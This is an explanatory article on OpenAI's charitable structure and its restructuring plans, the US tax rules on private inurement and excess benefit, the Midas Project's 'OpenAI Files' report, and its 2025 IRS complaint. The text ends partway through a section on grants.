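# The Midas Project's "OpenAI Files" and its tax complaint against OpenAI

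## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the rules it had to follow, 2015 to May 2025

The OpenAI Files is a report on the governance, leadership and safety record of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, published it in June 2025 with the Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group. In July 2025 the Midas Project asked the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to investigate whether OpenAI was breaking the rules for tax-exempt charities. OpenAI was then discussing a new corporate structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who allowed a version of it to proceed in October 2025.

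This kind of complaint is possible because OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and in 2025 that charity, the OpenAI nonprofit, still controlled the business that sells ChatGPT.

### The charity of 2015

OpenAI, Inc. filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. The certificate, which accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California's charity registry, limited the corporation to charitable and educational purposes, specifically funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. It barred anyone from drawing private gain from the corporation and irrevocably dedicated its property to those purposes. If the corporation dissolved, its remaining assets had to go to another charity or to a government.

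OpenAI (2015) argued in its launch announcement that, as a nonprofit, it could do research free of financial obligations and concentrate on a good outcome for everyone. The founders were also thinking about competition with Google. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from law professors, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, quotes an email that Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in May 2015, before OpenAI was founded. Altman wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested that the technology could belong to the world through a nonprofit while the staff got "startup-like compensation if it works".

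Donors committed $1 billion at the launch. OpenAI (2024) later reported that it had received $137 million in cash, plus computing credits and discounts from cloud providers.

The IRS recognised the charity as tax-exempt in November 2016, two months after it applied. The Associated Press obtained the application and described it in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, published by ABC News. OpenAI wrote in the application that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organisations and no role in developing commercial products. It later did both, but a charity may change its plans if it reports the change on its annual tax returns. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had done so.

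### The capped-profit company of 2019

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that advanced AI would take far more computing power than donations could buy. To raise money from investors without giving them control, it set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the charity.

OpenAI (2019) announced the new company, OpenAI LP, as a partnership. The nonprofit managed the business as general partner, and its board controlled the company. Investors and employees were limited partners, with a financial stake but no control. They all signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came before their returns, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the partners' interests might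 conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts.

The cap limited the total each limited partner could take out, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors' cap was 100 times the money they put in. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could together take out something over $10 billion before any excess went to the nonprofit. A cap this high made sense only if one shared OpenAI's expectation that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff.

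The 100x cap applied only to that first round. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion later in 2019, was not part of it. OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, which collects the public evidence, found Altman putting the cap in "single digits" by 2021. It also noted press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. A cap rising at that rate doubles in about four years, so if the reports were right, the limit was already loosening before OpenAI proposed to drop it.

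The nonprofit also moved assets into the new company in 2019, and the price of that transfer matters under the tax rules. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the nonprofit received a capped equity stake in return, on top of its right to the excess, and that the price was based on an independent valuation.

### Two plans to replace it

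In 2019, OpenAI guessed that it would take about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. By the end of 2024, it was citing the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing in AI. OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its lawyers later told California that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made near-term changes to it a condition of investing. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, cited a *New York Times* report that the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut a $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

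On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published its first plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders, a stated public benefit, and the interests of others affected by the company's conduct. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for PBC shares, at a value set by independent advisers, and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said little about the caps on investors' returns, but Fortune (2024) judged that any such limit was likely to change.

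The nonprofit would therefore have gained wealth it could spend but lost control of the AI. Not for Private Gain criticized this loss of control and set out which safeguards would be lost with it. I think the signatories' best argument is that investors had complained about an unfamiliar capital structure, which is a reason to change the shares but not to take control away from the charity's board.

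The letter argued that a PBC's directors owe the public no enforceable duty. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance profit against other interests, and shareholders mostly want them to give more weight to profit.

On 5 May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI conceded that the nonprofit would keep control of the for-profit arm, which would still become a PBC with the nonprofit as a large shareholder (OpenAI, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), Altman told reporters that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be the nonprofit's own board members at first. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers added that the nonprofit could remove those directors at any time, and that the company could not be sold or change its mission without the nonprofit's consent.

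OpenAI would, however, remove the caps on investors' returns. Altman said the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. In a hypothetical case, if an investor put in $1 billion under a cap of 10 times and the stake eventually returned $50 billion, the investor would keep $10 billion and the nonprofit would get $40 billion. With ordinary stock, the investor would keep all $50 billion, and the nonprofit would get only what its own shares earned. But if OpenAI did only moderately well, the nonprofit would earn something from shares and nothing from a right to returns above the cap. Whether the exchange was fair to the nonprofit therefore depended on how many shares it got, which OpenAI had not disclosed as of May 2025.

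The nonprofit's control was also less settled than the announcement suggested. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles, told ProMarket that a nonprofit without a majority of the shares would need outsize voting rights over how the company develops AI. In a second letter, Not for Private Gain (2025) said the new plan might be "a step in the right direction" and asked for the details, which OpenAI and the two states did not settle until October.

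### What the tax law requires

Section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts organisations "organized and operated exclusively" for charitable, scientific, educational and similar purposes, provided that "no part of the net earnings" benefits a private shareholder or individual. This wording creates two tests and two prohibitions.

The organisational test concerns the founding documents, which must limit the organisation to exempt purposes and, as the IRS's *Organizational test* explains, permanently dedicate its assets to such purposes, even after it dissolves. OpenAI's 2015 certificate follows this formula closely. The operational test concerns conduct, and a charity with a huge business is at greater risk of failing it. A charity must operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes, but "exclusively" here means "primarily", so an organisation passes if no more than an insubstantial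 part of its activities falls outside those purposes. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), notes that "insubstantial" has no clear threshold.

Private inurement occurs when a charity's earnings or assets go to insiders, meaning people with influence over the charity, whatever their title. The law formally bans all inurement, and the IRS holds that any amount is grounds for revoking the charity's tax exemption. The rule against private benefit covers advantages to anyone, insider or not, but it allows a benefit that is incidental to the public good the charity does.

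The Treasury regulation on these tests, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), includes examples. In one, a museum exhibits and sells the work of unknown local artists and gives them 90% of the price. The museum promotes the arts and its trustees have no ties to the artists, but it fails the tests because the benefit to the artists is substantial. In another, a charity teaches a training programme owned by its president's company and pays the company royalties. It also fails, "regardless of whether the royalty payments" are reasonable.

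An excess benefit transaction is a narrower concept, a deal in which an insider (a "disqualified person" in the statute) receives more from a public charity than the insider gives. The IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* page counts benefits from every entity the charity controls, so an insider cannot avoid the rule by taking the money from a subsidiary. If the insider paid full value, there is no excess to tax. The training case shows that full value does not settle a charge of private benefit, so the independent valuation that OpenAI cites for 2019 would be a good answer to a charge of excess benefit but only a partial answer to one of private benefit.

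### Why a charity may own a company

None of these rules prohibits a charity from owning a business. A charity can hold shares as an investment or use a company to carry out its purpose, and the profits it receives remain charitable money. The Mozilla Foundation, which OpenAI's lawyers cited in defending OpenAI's tax status, owns the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser. *Elon Musk's lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI's problems* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that in 1998 the IRS also began letting nonprofit clinics team up with for-profit partners, as long as the nonprofit kept final control. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, told Hetzner that profit and mission can coexist if the mission takes precedence.

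That condition makes nonprofit control important beyond good governance, because a charity that cannot direct the company has trouble showing that the company's work serves the charity's purpose. The Associated Press also found that nonprofit lawyers generally agreed OpenAI had gone to great lengths to comply, but some wondered whether it had outgrown what the rules were made for. In late 2024 investors valued OpenAI's business at $157 billion, while the nonprofit's tax return for 2023 listed net assets of $21 million.

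### What a breach would cost

Until Congress created the excess-benefit taxes in 1996, the IRS had few options between doing nothing and revoking a charity's exemption. The people who gained owe these taxes, not the charity. If a charity sold an insider shares worth $150 million for $50 million, the excess benefit would be $100 million, and the insider would owe 25% of it, or $25 million.

The insider must also correct the deal, essentially by paying back the excess, before the IRS sends a formal notice of deficiency or assesses the tax, whichever comes first. An insider who misses this deadline owes a further 200%, or $200 million, which brings the total tax to $225 million. According to the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* page on excise taxes, the IRS may cancel this second tax if the insider corrects the deal within a later 90-day period, and if the insider has repaid part of the excess,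 the 200% applies only to the rest. Ignoring interest, an insider who had returned $60 million would owe a second tax of $80 million instead of $200 million.

Directors and officers who knowingly approve such a deal face a tax of 10% of the excess, capped at $20,000 per transaction, which is 0.02% of a $100 million excess. They can usually avoid the tax by relying on a reasoned written opinion from a lawyer, accountant or valuer who knew the facts.

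Revocation affects the charity itself, because its income becomes taxable and donors can no longer deduct their gifts. For a charity whose wealth is mostly a stake in one company, the tax on income and gains from that stake would probably cost more than the lost donations. The IRS can revoke an exemption with or without imposing excess-benefit taxes, but its examiners' manual, *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, treats revocation as a step for organisations that no longer function as charities. Examiners consider how large the transactions were relative to the charity's real work, whether there were several, what safeguards the charity had, and whether it tried to correct the problem. Repayment after the IRS has found the problem is never enough by itself to save the exemption.

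### Who can enforce the rules

The IRS decides whether an organisation keeps its federal tax exemption and whether insiders owe the special taxes, but the states supervise its charitable mission. For OpenAI, those states are Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters and holds charitable assets. Under Delaware law, the people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets, and the attorney general can enforce that duty in court. The attorneys general can therefore contest a restructuring even if it breaks no tax rule. If the nonprofit lost its tax exemption, its property would still have to serve its charitable purpose.

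Ordinary members of the public have almost no way to enforce the OpenAI nonprofit's legal duties in court. Shareholders can sue the directors of a business, but the nonprofit had no stock, and under its early bylaws its only members were its directors. Its beneficiary is humanity, and if everyone who might gain from AGI could sue, the number of possible lawsuits would be practically unlimited. The law instead leaves enforcement to the attorney general, with narrow exceptions for directors and for people with a special interest in the charity.

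When Elon Musk, a co-founder and major donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, experts doubted that even a donor had standing, the legal right to bring such a case. Musk also asked California for relator status, which would have allowed him to sue in the state's name. The state refused in April 2025 and, according to OpenAI's lawyers, left questions about the tax exemption to the IRS. That same month, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had already written to the office several times, but neither he nor the coalition could make it act.

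## The OpenAI Files, June 2025

The Midas Project had no more power over the attorneys general than Weissman or the coalition did, but it could gather the evidence against OpenAI in one place. It published *The OpenAI Files* (2025) with the Tech Oversight Project on 18 June 2025, while California and Delaware were still reviewing OpenAI's second plan.

### The two groups

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project in early 2024, after working for nonprofits including The Humane League, an animal-welfare group. In *Announcing The Midas Project*, Johnston (2024) wrote that it would use public advocacy to push AI companies towards stronger self-governance. Its first campaign targeted Cognition, a startup building coding agents. Johnston said Cognition had told the public almost nothing about how it would evaluate risks. The Midas Project is a 501(c)(3) charity, and most of its campaigners are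 volunteers. Johnston was its only employee in August 2025, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*.

The Tech Oversight Project is a political campaign group that lobbies for antitrust and online safety laws. According to press notices collected by the group, it launched in early 2022, funded mainly by the Economic Security Project and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic network of eBay's founder.

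The two groups stated that they had received no funding or help from Elon Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other OpenAI competitor. They had reason to expect accusations of such ties, because a month earlier OpenAI's lawyers had told California that critics' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors".

### What kind of report it is

The OpenAI Files is an interactive website of more than 50 pages and 10,000 words. Johnston spent about a year collecting the material and a month on the report, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). The groups drew on more than 200 sources, including corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and news stories. Most of this material was already public, so the reliability of each finding depends on the document or reporting behind it.

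Johnston told The Verge that the OpenAI Files was "an archival project" and that readers should draw their own conclusions, but the tone is less neutral than that. The groups call the restructuring "the final unmasking of a company". In the Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the group's director, Sacha Haworth, accused Altman of having "repeatedly lied to board members" and "engaged in self-dealing", but cited no finding by a court or regulator.

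The groups sorted their material into four areas: the restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

### The restructuring

OpenAI had already confirmed much of what the groups wrote about the restructuring, including the end of the profit caps. Its lawyers' letter to California had also confirmed the investors' conditions. The groups went a little further by writing that investors had demanded unlimited returns. That detail comes from press reports that Not for Private Gain had cited in April, not from the letter.

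It is less clear how badly OpenAI needed the change. The lawyers claimed that the structure had put investors off, but Garrison Lovely, a journalist who obtained their letter and published the story in the newsletter Obsolete, noted that Bloomberg had described OpenAI's October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed. Both can be true, but an oversubscribed round makes it harder to argue that the old structure left OpenAI short of money.

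The groups' other finding is a legal argument that the nonprofit would keep control in name but lose authority in practice. This argument matters most to the report's case.

"The OpenAI Files" begins with the duty that the nonprofit's directors owe to its charitable purpose. In the press release, Johnston called this duty "a legal obligation to every reader of this report", which is only loosely true, because the attorneys general are responsible for enforcing it.

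Under the old structure, that duty extended to the business because the mission came before profit and the nonprofit's board directed the company. The attorneys general could therefore oversee the business by supervising the board.

A PBC has neither link by default. Its directors must balance the mission against other interests, no matter who elected them. A controlling shareholder can choose directors and vote on major transactions, but it does not manage the company. The attorneys general would then supervise a charity that votes shares in an AI company instead of running it.

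### Testing the argument

The May follow-up letter to Not for Private Gain compares six safeguards under the existing structure and under OpenAI's two plans. Most of the safeguards come from Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023, and the last is a promise in the OpenAI Charter.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
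| Leaders owe the purpose a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Rumoured no | No |
| OpenAI commits to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

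The qualification "by default" matters because the coalition, with few published details from OpenAI, assumed Delaware's standard rules, which a company can modify in its certificate of incorporation. The table therefore shows one certain loss, three losses that OpenAI could still prevent, and two open questions.

On control, OpenAI's lawyers pointed to the nonprofit's power to remove the PBC's directors, which settled a point the coalition had listed as unclear. Tyler Whitmer, who signed the letter, told Lovely that the power was welcome but "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit already had.

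The coalition had also explained why the power to fire directors might not be enough. Suppose the PBC's directors decided to release a profitable model that the nonprofit's board thought too dangerous. The nonprofit could replace them, but the new directors would have to balance the same interests. They might conclude that the law required the same decision, even if they expected to be fired for it.

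This is right about the directors' duty, but it probably understates what the power could achieve. Balancing leaves directors a lot of discretion, and those who depend on the nonprofit for their seats have an obvious reason to use it as the nonprofit would like. As a large shareholder, the nonprofit could presumably also sue directors who neglected the mission, though the coalition knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit.

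Some evidence also suggests that investors thought OpenAI had conceded little. After the May announcement, SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that from the company's perspective "nothing has really changed". Executives have reason to sound reassuring on such calls, so the remark only modestly supports the groups' view.

The removal power is also of little use if the nonprofit does not know what the company is doing. In its September update, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported early warning signs that the nonprofit was overseeing the PBC less closely than the states intended in their agreements with OpenAI.

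The coalition wanted OpenAI to write the old priority into the PBC's certificate, so that the PBC's directors would owe their primary duty to the mission. It also wanted OpenAI either to give the nonprofit at least the powers it had held over the old company or to create an equally strong form of outside enforcement.

### Altman's integrity

The material on Altman mixes undisputed events with the opinions of people who worked with him. The nonprofit's board did remove him in November 2023, saying it had lost confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI, and he returned five days later.

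Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, said Sam Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button". In *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, Nolan (2025) traced both remarks to an article by Karen Hao in The Atlantic. Hao's book *Empire of AI* is the source for a claim that Dario and Daniela Amodei, two former OpenAI executives, described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, a direct competitor, which is a reason to give that opinion less weight. Murati's and Sutskever's opinions are harder to discount because they worked closely with Altman until 2024.

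The groups also alleged that Altman had falsely told the board that OpenAI's lawyers had approved an exemption from a safety process, and had falsely told one director that another wanted a third removed. Press accounts connect the second allegation to a dispute in October 2023 over an academic paper by Helen Toner, then a director, which Altman considered critical of OpenAI. These allegations are more useful than general judgments of character because witnesses or records could confirm or refute them.

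The OpenAI Files also alleges that Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman led before OpenAI, forced him out. Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him, and its co-founder Paul Graham has said that the partners wanted him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI.

In Altman's defence, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that virtually all OpenAI employees had supported his return. A former employee who signed the staff letter told Lovely that the company was in the middle of a tender offer, which let employees sell shares, and that people had millions of dollars at stake. By this account, many signed because they thought the company would otherwise collapse. The letter is therefore weak evidence that employees trusted Altman.

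### The exit agreements

The report's best-documented finding concerns the agreements OpenAI gave departing employees. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed in May 2024 that these barred people from ever criticising OpenAI, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

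Piper then obtained hundreds of pages of internal documents. A separation letter told departing employees with vested equity to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". In two cases that Vox reviewed, employees had only seven days to accept the termination papers or risk losing their equity.

How much OpenAI's leaders knew is less certain. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. His signature was on the separation letter. Altman apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Business Insider reported that in April 2023 he had signed the incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. According to Piper, several passages in those documents gave OpenAI almost arbitrary power over that equity.

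Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. That is a reasonable suspicion, but a signature does not prove that he had read those passages or knew how staff were using them. OpenAI told Gizmodo that it had never taken away an employee's vested equity and never would, but this does not deny that it had threatened to.

### Safety commitments

OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received it. Of the safety commitments OpenAI allegedly missed, this one is the clearest because it specified an amount, but outsiders cannot check how OpenAI allocates its computing power.

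The groups also accused OpenAI of rushing its safety tests. OpenAI tested GPT-4o, released in May 2024, for catastrophic risks in a single week, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said the week was long enough but that the timing had been "squeezed". Another insider said, "We basically failed at the process," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which quotes the same report. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began. A spokesman acknowledged that the launch was stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

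Everyone agrees that the testing was quick, but they disagree about whether it was good enough. The pressure does not seem to have eased afterwards. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4.

### Conflicts of interest

The groups published their best guess at Altman's personal investments, which included Helion Energy, Reddit, Stripe and Retro Biosciences. They linked all four to OpenAI through partnerships, supply deals or possible acquisitions, and argued that Altman could therefore gain from OpenAI's growth without owning shares in it.

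The OpenAI Files' criticism of the board rests on how Altman defined independence, so it doesn't require guessing what any director owns. Altman told Congress in 2023 that independent directors "do not hold equity in OpenAI". By that definition, a director can own a large stake in one of OpenAI's business partners and still count as independent.

The groups added that OpenAI had announced no recusals from the restructuring decision. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence, since a director can step aside without one. OpenAI's lawyers had told California that the board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy after the events of 2023. The Midas Project raised the directors' business ties again in July, as a tax matter.

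### Which findings could support a legal claim

Much of the report describes broken promises that the public had no obvious way to enforce, such as the pledge of computing power. The complaints about rushed testing are similar. If Altman misled the board, that was mainly a reason for the board to dismiss him. Employees who received the exit agreements might have had a legal claim. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

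The restructuring is different because the attorneys general can act to protect the nonprofit's purpose and property. Removing the profit cap would break a public promise, and it would also take property from the nonprofit, which owned the right to returns above the cap. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from nonprofits and labour leaders, had already accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets be "diverted for private profit". OpenAI's lawyers replied that those assets were mainly the nonprofit's stakes in the business, and that nobody had diverted them. A claim about the cap would therefore depend on what the nonprofit got in exchange.

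The conflicts of interest could strengthen such a claim if directors with outside stakes helped set the price. The groups showed that this was possible but did not show that it had happened.

### Proposed reforms and reception

The groups asked OpenAI to keep the profit caps, keep putting its mission first, and accept oversight strong enough to hold it to its past commitments. They also wanted its leaders vetted more closely for integrity and conflicts of interest. The demands about the mission and oversight are close to the coalition's, and OpenAI answered them in its October restructuring.

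The Verge and Fortune covered the report within two days. Nolan wrote in Fortune that news outlets had already published much of the information, and that the groups hoped to raise awareness by collecting it. OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune.

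## The July 2025 tax complaint and OpenAI's response

Within a month of publishing the OpenAI Files, the Midas Project filed a complaint against OpenAI with the IRS, first reported by the New York Post. According to The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat* (2025), the group accused OpenAI of abandoning safeguards meant to protect the nonprofit's charitable status and of tolerating conflicts of interest involving Altman and the board. It also objected to OpenAI giving grants in the form of credits for its own products.

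### What happens to an IRS complaint

Anyone can complain about a charity by sending the IRS a short form, Form 13909, with whatever evidence they have. IRS staff then decide whether to examine the charity. The person who complained has no further role and can't appeal if the IRS does nothing.

Federal law also bars the IRS from disclosing taxpayer information, including whether it has opened an examination. The Midas Project may therefore never learn the outcome of its complaint unless OpenAI discloses it.

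Some outcomes of the complaint would be hard to hide. The IRS publishes revocations of tax-exempt status because donors need to know whether they can deduct their gifts, and a charity that contests a revocation does so in open court. Excess-benefit taxes are less visible because the insider owes them, but a charity must state on its public annual return whether it took part in an excess benefit transaction.

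By early December 2026, no IRS action on the complaint was publicly known. OpenAI's return for 2024, signed in November 2025, still described the nonprofit as a 501(c)(3) organisation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the nonprofit had become the country's largest charity. The IRS therefore seems very unlikely to have revoked its tax-exempt status so far, but it could have examined OpenAI and closed the case, or could still be examining it. The IRS generally has three years after a charity files a return to assess tax, so it could normally do so until late 2027 for the 2023 return, which Altman signed in November 2024.

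A stock market listing might reveal more, because companies that sell shares to the public must describe material risks. A serious threat to the tax status of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI would probably count as one. Grinstein (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*, reported that OpenAI had taken the first step towards a listing in June 2026.

### The safeguards OpenAI reported

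OpenAI described its safeguards to the IRS in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. It listed four:

- The nonprofit controls the for-profit subsidiaries.
- The subsidiaries' governing documents put the charitable purpose ahead of maximising profits for the other participants.
- The structure keeps the subsidiaries' activities from flowing through to the nonprofit.
- Contracts with the nonprofit are on arm's-length terms, or on better terms for the nonprofit.

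By July 2025 OpenAI had announced a new structure but not adopted it, so most of this allegation was about the future. Under the May plan, the nonprofit would keep control, at least formally. Turning the business into a PBC would not harm the separation of activities, since a corporation is normally a separate taxpayer. Whether the nonprofit got arm's-length terms would depend on how many shares it received in exchange for its old rights. The priority of the charitable purpose was most at risk, since by default a PBC's directors do not have to put it first.

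Even dropping that priority would not automatically break the tax rules. The IRS would have to find that the nonprofit could no longer make the business serve its charitable purpose, and the best evidence would be a case where the board tried to put the mission first and failed.

Nonprofits and labour leaders argued in their April 2025 *Petition for Attorney General Action* to California that OpenAI's nonprofit board had lost control in November 2023, when Microsoft and other profit-motivated parties overturned its decision to fire Altman. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit had emerged "stronger than ever", adding five independent directors within months. Records from the five days between Altman's firing and his return could help settle this. If the directors still believed that firing him was right for the mission but gave in to investors' threats, the petitioners have a good example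 of lost control. But the directors were doing their job if they decided that losing nearly all the staff would hurt the mission more than keeping him.

OpenAI also answered "yes" on the return to a question about following a written policy or procedure for joint ventures, but then explained that it had no written joint venture policy covering its own subsidiaries. An examiner might well ask about this, but whether OpenAI actually followed the four safeguards matters much more.

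### Altman's two jobs and possible equity

Altman led both the charity and the business. For 2023, OpenAI reported that he worked an average of five hours a week for the nonprofit and 35 for related organisations. Those organisations paid him $64,957, plus an estimated $11,044 in other compensation. Holding both jobs is legal, and the pay does not seem excessive.

The Midas Project was more worried about what Altman might receive later. TechStory reported that the complaint referred to equity he could gain in a restructured OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion. OpenAI replied that Altman held no equity in the company. That is a good answer to any claim that he had already received shares, but it doesn't rule out a later grant.

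A later grant to Altman would be legal if his total pay were reasonable for his work. If OpenAI gave him 1% of a company worth $300 billion, he would receive $3 billion in shares. If his work justified only $1 billion, the excess benefit would be $2 billion, and he would owe a first tax of $500 million and have to correct the deal.

How the board approved the grant would matter too. The IRS presumes that an insider's pay is reasonable if people without a conflict of interest approve it, rely on data about comparable pay, and record their reasons at the time. The IRS then has to produce evidence that the pay was too high. OpenAI reported that the nonprofit did not use this process for its chief executive's pay in 2023, and explained that a related organisation had paid or reimbursed the pay. That organisation may have followed a similar process.

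According to the same return, three of the listed directors and officers already held profits interests, meaning rights to share in a company's future profits, through an arrangement that OpenAI explained without naming them. OpenAI's lawyers defended employees' financial interests as necessary to attract the people who could build safe AGI. Tax law allows such compensation as long as the total package is reasonable, but that can't be judged here because the value of what each person received is again missing.

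The April petitioners raised a different example, the venture fund OpenAI Startup Fund, which had $175 million of commitments by May 2023. They wrote that Altman had owned the fund and withheld this from the board, and that he gave up control in March 2024. Defenders had said the fund was put in his name only because that was a quick way to start it. If so, the arrangement was careless but not necessarily a tax violation. To show inurement, the IRS would need evidence that fees, profits or some other benefit from the fund reached Altman.

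### Altman's outside investments

The complaint also covered Altman's stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. The Midas Project named Helion, which is developing fusion power; Retro Biosciences, which works on extending healthy life; and the payments company Stripe. Saying that Altman held no OpenAI equity does not answer this allegation.

OpenAI would have provided an excess benefit only if it gave one of these companies more than it got back. The evidence would include the contract price, what other suppliers charged, and whether Altman took part in the decision. Stripe should be the easiest to check because it sells payment services to many businesses. Helion would be much harder because nobody was selling fusion electricity in 2025, so an examiner would have no market price for comparison.

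The size of Altman's stake also matters. Under the excess-benefit rules, a corporation itself counts as an insider if insiders hold more than 35% of its voting power. If his stake is smaller, the IRS would have to trace a benefit to Altman himself or rely on the broader rule against private benefit. In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked whether companies were using charitable money to inflate the value of startups in which their executives had interests.

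### Three directors' businesses

The Midas Project named three other directors of the nonprofit. Bret Taylor, the chair, co-founded Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service offers chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI. Adebayo Ogunlesi leads Global Infrastructure Partners, which invests in energy and data centres.

Their positions were publicly known, but when OpenAI's lawyers introduced Taylor to California's attorney general, they left out Sierra and listed only his earlier roles at Salesforce, Twitter and Facebook. Sierra was the business tie most relevant to Taylor's independence, though its omission proves nothing about any deal.

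Taylor's company, Sierra, and D'Angelo's, Quora, could benefit by buying from OpenAI at too low a price. If the companies paid the same prices as similar customers, the directors would have a conflict of interest but no excess benefit. If OpenAI gave either company a special discount or early access to a model without getting equal value in return, that would be a reason to investigate.

The allegation about Ogunlesi is weaker unless OpenAI signed a contract with a business that his firm owned or financed. He might profit if OpenAI's growth raised demand for data centres, but so would every other investor in them, and such a gain would not come from a transaction with the charity. If there was a contract, the allegation would depend on the price and his role in approving it.

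Disclosure and recusal would help all three directors, but neither would make an overpriced deal lawful. For 2023, OpenAI reported that it had a written conflict-of-interest policy and required annual disclosures. Its explanation of how it enforced the policy was weaker. OpenAI said only that the secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy each year and answered their questions.

OpenAI also reported no excess benefit transactions and no business deals above the reporting thresholds between the nonprofit and its insiders or their companies. These answers don't clear the three directors, because Taylor had joined the board only in late November 2023, Ogunlesi was not yet a director, and the question about business deals covered only the nonprofit itself. A contract between Sierra and OpenAI's for-profit arm could therefore be missing from the return, though the IRS could still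 count any excess benefit from it.

### Grants and product credits

OpenAI's 2023 tax return contradicts part of the complaint's account of grants. OpenAI reported $2,641,712 in grants by the nonprofit, and the return's schedules list them as cash. New York University received $395,000 for work on ethics and journalism. Duke University received $333,333 for research on AI morality, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, received the same amount.

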